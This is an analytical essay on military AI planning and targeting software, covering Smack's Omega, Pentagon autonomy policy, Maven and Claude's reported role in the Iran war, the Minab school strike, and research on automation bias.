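The planning-team test that Scale cites had control groups, unlike the War College game. But it covered only mission analysis, so it didn't test any plan against an enemy.

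### What a fair trial of Omega would measure

A trial of Omega should measure the time from the first document to the approved plan, including the time spent preparing the data and correcting the chosen option. Each staff should plan some scenarios with Omega and others with its usual software, after enough training on both. Half the staffs should start with Omega. People outside Smack should write the scenarios and keep them secret until the trial begins, so that the company can't adjust the software to fit them.

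Judges should work blind and score both the plans that commanders approve and the top few options Omega offered. Options that nobody would have read should not count for or against Omega. The testers could also plant known faults in some options, such as a tanker aircraft without enough fuel, and record how many the staff caught. That would show how well the staff reject bad plans, which the DASH figures don't measure.

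A team of experienced officers should then play the enemy against each approved plan, with time to study it and respond. Simulation can help estimate losses, but it should not be the only basis for judging a plan. Gallitelli quotes a 1988 congressional publication that raised questions about whether a combat model or its scenario was biased towards one side, and how much the result depended on its assumptions. Testers could run the same plans in two simulators built by different teams and investigate any plan that wins in only one.

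The smaller the difference in success rates, the more plans testers need to detect it. If half of the plans made without Omega succeed and 90 per cent of those made with it do, about 20 plans from each group would give testers an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap by the usual statistical standard. If the true rates were 60 and 80 per cent, they would need about 80 from each. These rates are invented, and both estimates assume that the plans are independent. A trial in which a few staffs each write many plans would need more.

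The military could run that many trials of plan repair because each takes less than an hour. Besides removing an aircraft, testers could cut a communications link or feed in a false report, then measure how long the staff took to approve a change and how much of the original plan still worked. Campaign planning takes days or weeks, so a trial could include only a handful of campaign plans. The testers should report results for repair and campaign planning separately, since good results on repair would not show that Omega can plan a campaign.

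## Human control when software proposes the targets

Smack wants military officers, rather than software companies, to decide how the armed forces use its products. In WIRED's *AI JOE*, Markoff said that troops swear an oath to serve lawfully and that the people who make sure the technology "is used ethically need to be in a uniform". He has also said nobody he knows of in the Pentagon is discussing full automation of the kill chain.

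In August, Markoff proposed keeping people in the process where they are "ethically and strategically valuable", but neither he nor Smack Technologies has listed those steps. The company criticised other firms for automating only single drones or swarms, and argued that autonomy has to work "at the level of the campaign, not the platform". An officer might still approve every strike in such a campaign. But if software has already chosen the month's forty targets and left out the rest, the officer may be approving strikes in a plan that nobody has examined as a whole.

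A good argument for leaving responsibility with military officers is that they answer to military law and, through their commanders, to elected politicians, while a start-up answers to its investors. But officers can only take real responsibility for what they can check. Smack decides what its models' training rewards, how Omega ranks options and which pros and cons it lists for them. If one of those choices is bad, an officer who relies on Omega in good faith could take the blame for an engineer's mistake.

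James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, also argues for full automation in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), which gives his own opinion. He says a military that insists on human control during the fighting will lose the first decisive battles of a future war. People would decide whether to start the war, and software would then follow a commander's intent that might run to tens of thousands of pages, because it would have to spell out every moral limit that a human subordinate would understand without being told. Lacey's forecast depends on AI that can match people at every cognitive task, and he accepts that such systems may fail in new situations. But if he is right about the competition, officials' current discussions are a weak guide to what they will want once an enemy automates.

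Critics doubt that keeping a human in the loop, which means requiring a person's approval before a step goes ahead, gives much control even now. The Next Web raised the concern that approval could become rubber-stamping if options arrive too quickly to question. Maoz (2026), in *Why Having 'Humans in the Loop' in an AI War*, calls the safeguard an illusion because people don't really understand how AI works inside. Extra time would help with the speed but not with the lack of understanding, which is a smaller problem for the parts of Omega that use classical planning.

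Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, made a more practical criticism with Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price in their article *Humans in the Loop*. They argue that lawmakers often respond to a risky algorithm by adding a person without working out what that person should do. An officer might be there to catch errors, which requires time, independent information and the authority to refuse, or to take responsibility, which requires only a signature. Markoff's phrase "ethically valuable" could describe either job.

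*Pentagon Accelerates Military AI Deployment with Smack Technologies Funding*, an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classes the August round as an "AI hazard", meaning it could plausibly lead to harm but hasn't yet. The OECD labels the text as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat the monitor as its official view. The entry relies on news about the funding and adds no evidence about how Omega behaves.

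### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It requires weapon systems with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". A single standard would be hard to write, because a crew defending a ship against a missile has seconds to decide and a staff planning a campaign has weeks. But the vague wording makes it hard to show that anyone has broken the rule.

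*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the directive's 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor used the phrase "human in the loop," though many people assume the directive requires one. The same is true of the 2023 version, which classifies weapons by whether the system or an operator selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous one attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find possible targets, point them out, rank those the operator has selected and time the shot.

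Both kinds must go through realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. They must keep to the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or ask the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and switch functions off, and the relevant staff must be able to audit the technology and its data.

Three senior officials must also normally approve an autonomous system before formal development and again before the military fields it. The directive exempts some systems from this review, such as supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden missile attacks. The deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases.

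The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Omega does not fire weapons, so on a plain reading the directive does not cover it when a staff takes its plan and issues the orders separately. That could change if someone connected Omega to launchers, because the Pentagon's definition of a weapon system includes related equipment that the weapon needs to work.

| Arrangement | Likely status | Senior review |
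|---|---|---|
| Omega proposes targets, and the staff chooses among them and issues orders separately | Not a weapon system | No |
| Omega is linked to launchers, but an operator selects every target | Part of a semi-autonomous weapon system | No |
| Omega is linked to launchers and can add targets itself | Part of an autonomous weapon system | Yes, unless an exemption or waiver applies |

Plan repair could move software from the second row to the third. Suppose a commander approves missiles against three particular radars, and one launcher breaks down. If the linked software assigns another missile to the same radar, a person has still selected the target. If a fourth radar switches on and the software sends the missile there instead, the software has selected the target. The commander can't avoid this by approving "any radar of this type" in advance, because under the directive a general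 type of target is not a specific group.

Planning software that falls outside the directive is still subject to other rules. The law of war applies to every strike, however it was planned. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles require that its staff stay responsible for AI, understand it well enough and be able to switch it off. But a congressional watchdog that surveyed projects including weapons for recognising targets found in October that the Pentagon doesn't always follow its own guidance closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

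### Attempts to change the rules

On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego's office said the order was meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". No revised directive had appeared by early December.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order because he worried that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or limit commanders' use of their own judgement. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described a fierce argument in Washington over whether the government has adequate safeguards for using AI to drop bombs.

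CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that runs the kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, which is the change that would matter most to Smack. Omega could then face the directive's testing rules even when it isn't connected to a launcher. This makes sense because an error in a campaign plan can affect hundreds of strikes, while an error in one missile usually affects one. But databases, weather forecasts and spreadsheets also shape strikes, and officials can't review every update to all of them. A rule that covered software only when it proposes or ranks targets would be easier to apply.

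Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends the smaller change of tightening definitions. It attributes part of the confusion to people using terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "agentic warfare" interchangeably.

Congress is considering its own rules. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version as part of the defence bill for fiscal 2027 (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The rules would require human supervision, a way to intervene, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would have to keep a register of failures and near misses, and could not let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee otherwise backs the Pentagon's push to use more autonomous weapons and AI.

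The records would help investigators find out whether a bad target came from the software, its data or the person who approved it. The Senate version also has DOT&E judge whether systems work against an enemy that adapts. The Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, on top of the staff cuts Hegseth ordered in 2025.

The House Armed Services Committee's version includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and a section on updating the policy for autonomous systems, but Liang says it gives the Pentagon more freedom over the details than the Senate version does. In the summer she thought it was uncertain whether the Senate rules would get through Congress, and no final law had appeared by early December. The previous year's defence law already requires a standard way of assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, according to LawAI.

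International rules are further away. UN-backed talks in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had supported negotiating a binding ban, but any one country can block a deal because the talks work by consensus. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and says it left open whether any future measures would be binding. Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover software that only proposes targets to an officer.

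### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

The United States began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, using software to propose targets on a larger scale than in any exercise. Project Maven started in 2017 as a way to search drone video. A speaker in a Carnegie Endowment interview recalled five people watching a screen all day and still missing a lot.

By 2026 the Maven Smart System covered much more of the kill chain. According to Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, its models analyse images and other data, classify objects and give each possible detection a confidence score. Once someone has formally identified a target, Maven recommends weapons and ranks courses of action. An officer then authorises the strike or passes it up for further approval. This overlaps with what Smack offers, though it is unclear from this description whether Maven coordinates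 dozens of strikes over weeks.

Accounts of Claude's role differ. Vision of Humanity says Claude turned intelligence reports into plain language for officers and analysts. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The difference matters because an error in suggesting targets can put a building on the list in the first place, rather than mislead an officer who is already studying it. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, also said its forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day, but these may not have been the same targets. Either use of Claude would have fitted Anthropic's contract limits as long as a person approved each strike.

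Lacey writes that American forces carried out over 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 342 a day. Vision of Humanity cites Central Command for more than 13,000 targets by 9 April, the 41st day, which gives about 317 a day. The two totals are consistent if there was little bombing in the last three days. However, Lacey counts strikes while Central Command counts targets, and a large target may need several strikes. The total is plausible and has an official source, but "342 strikes a day" is more precise than the evidence allows.

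It's harder to say how much of this pace came from AI. Lacey says, without giving a source, that Maven made targeting five times faster and Claude made it another ten times faster, a fiftyfold gain. In 1991 the American-led coalition flew roughly 40,000 strikes against Iraq in six weeks without anything like Maven, so a high rate of bombing doesn't show that AI caused it.

AI may have made more difference to the number of people required. According to Vision of Humanity, 20 soldiers using Maven in an exercise handled a targeting workload that took 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The military then set a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign in Iran, said that processes that used to take hours or days now took seconds. His statement doesn't confirm that his command reached the goal. The command had no obvious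 need to reach it, because at that rate a staff would get through a day's 342 strikes in about 21 minutes.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults died. Vision of Humanity reports 175 deaths in total, and The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an estimated 120 children died.

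The school had once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base. Satellite images indicate that a wall or other boundary had separated the two since 2016. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation held the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command had set the missile's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Two people told The Washington Post (2026) that the first findings pointed to an American strike, which the paper attributed to a probable intelligence error.

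Later reports described several chances to catch the mistake. According to The Decoder, an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the war, but others missed the analyst's note, and the military's systems did not share information. Three people told CNN that officials later bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says these warnings appeared in the Pentagon's software for developing targets, and that officials ignored them for the sake of "expediency".

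If that account is right, people overrode a caution from the software, whereas the usual worry about AI is that a person will accept a machine's bad advice. The account would also mean that having a human in the loop was not enough, because people set the coordinates and skipped the check.

No public evidence shows that Maven or Claude chose the school. A guest on Science Friday mentioned speculation that a mistake by Claude had caused the strike, but Vision of Humanity says Maven's role, if any, is unconfirmed. AI could have contributed without choosing the target, for instance by summarising the old record without its date, or by sending officers targets so fast that they felt they had no time to check them. Investigators could test both ideas by examining what Maven displayed and how long officers spent on the file.

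AI might also have prevented the strike. A program could have compared the target list with public maps and blocked any strike near a school until someone had looked at a recent image. The program could have been simple, but it would have needed a rule that an officer in a hurry could not click past.

The law of war requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to do so. According to a legal analysis in Just Security, the neighbouring naval buildings were a lawful target, so the dispute is about the school. An honest mistake doesn't automatically break the law, because "feasible" depends on what the attackers could have checked at the time. The reported warnings make it much harder to argue that they couldn't have checked.

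The Associated Press (2026) reported in early July that the Pentagon had not formally released its findings more than 120 days after the strike. A US official told the AP that the military almost immediately had evidence that something had hit the school. Central Command had received the results of an independent investigation in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. An official said the findings were delayed because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

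Omega could fail in the same way. If a record listed the school as part of a naval base, Omega could choose the right missile and time and a safe route, and an officer could check all three without noticing anything wrong. Smack's database of units and weapons would help only if it kept the date and source of every entry and Omega blocked strike plans based on old information.

### Do people correct a machine's mistakes?

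Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite good reasons to doubt it. Most public evidence from war comes from testimony. One Israeli intelligence officer described spending 20 seconds checking that each person proposed by Lavender was male. Lavender is an AI system that at one point listed 37,000 possible targets in Gaza. The 20 seconds sounds more like a working habit than a limit set by the software. In the testimony quoted by Vision of Humanity, the officer said, "I would invest 20 seconds", and added that this saved a lot of time. Lacey, however, writes that Lavender left commanders "only 20 seconds to decide".

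Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, and Lauren Kahn measured this habit by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants received advice described as coming from a person or an AI system, and could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. If the same holds for officers, a short introductory course could make them worse at spotting Omega's mistakes. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the course would have to be tested to find out.

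Colin Holbrook and colleagues put people in charge of a simulated drone. Participants saw a quick series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then one of those pictures again without its mark. They decided from memory whether to fire, heard a robot's opinion, which was random, and chose again. When the robot disagreed with them, participants changed their minds in most cases, about two-thirds of the time in the larger of two studies. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, the level expected by chance.

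The researchers showed participants pictures of civilians killed in drone strikes to make them take the task seriously. But each picture in the test appeared for less than a second, so participants had good reason to doubt their memory, and nobody told them the robot was guessing. When your own information is poor, it is sensible to defer to an adviser that seems competent. The study shows how easily people assume an adviser is competent, but it doesn't show how often trained officers would make that assumption with a map and a target file in front of them.

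A 2025 trial led by Ihsan Qazi comes closer to expert work, though in medicine. The researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to judge its answers. Each doctor then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and other references. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for those who received unaltered advice, so neither training nor time fully protected them from the errors. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether doctors would have done better alone.

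More accurate software can also make its remaining mistakes harder to notice. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a tool missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. An officer who has seen Omega get 99 targets right will probably check the hundredth less carefully. Bad strikes could still fall overall, because there would be fewer mistakes to miss. But a reviewer's success at catching poor software's mistakes doesn't predict how well they will check good software.

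### Where the saved time goes

Supporters of faster planning can fairly answer critics that if software builds a plan in an hour instead of days, the staff has more time to check it. For example, a staff with 72 hours before an operation might now spend 60 building the plan and 12 reviewing it. With software that needs one hour, it could use the other 71 to confirm every old record, ask lawyers about difficult targets and have a second team look for weaknesses.

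The commander could also keep the review at 12 hours and attack after 13, or the staff could prepare five operations in 65 hours, with 12 hours of review for each. Smack's argument for decision dominance favours these uses. The company can't promise the full gain in both speed and review from the same saved hours.

Commanders may also use the saving to cut staff. If the 20 soldiers from the Maven exercise each worked 12 hours, their combined 240 hours would allow about 42 minutes of staff time for each of 342 strikes, or about 14 minutes for each of the 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran. A staff of 2,000 working the same shift would have had 24 hours for each of those targets. Most of that time would have gone to jobs that Maven now does, but some of the people doing them would have known the area and might have recognised a school.

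Commanders could use the software's logs to see where the time goes. The logs should record when an option appeared, when an officer approved it, which sources the officer opened in between, and how old the intelligence was. It would be useful to compare review times for similar targets before and after a staff adopts the software, along with the number of staff and strikes. Supporters of the software would have a strong argument if review time per target rose from ten minutes to thirty, and critics would have one if it stayed at ten while the number of strikes tripled.

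The doctors' results suggest that time alone isn't enough, so commanders also need to know how many mistakes the review catches. They can't judge this from officers' approval rate. If 99 per cent of the software's targets are sound, a perfect reviewer's approval rate is only one percentage point lower than that of someone who approves every target without looking.

Planting known faults, as in a trial of Omega, would measure whether officers review targets better with the software. Airport scanners already test screeners this way, by occasionally adding a false image of a weapon to the scan of a passenger's bag. In rehearsals, a military staff could add schools with outdated records to the target list. If officers caught nine in ten of them with the software and only six in ten without it, faster planning would have improved the review. The staff should also count how often officers bypass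 a warning, and require a named person to give a reason each time.
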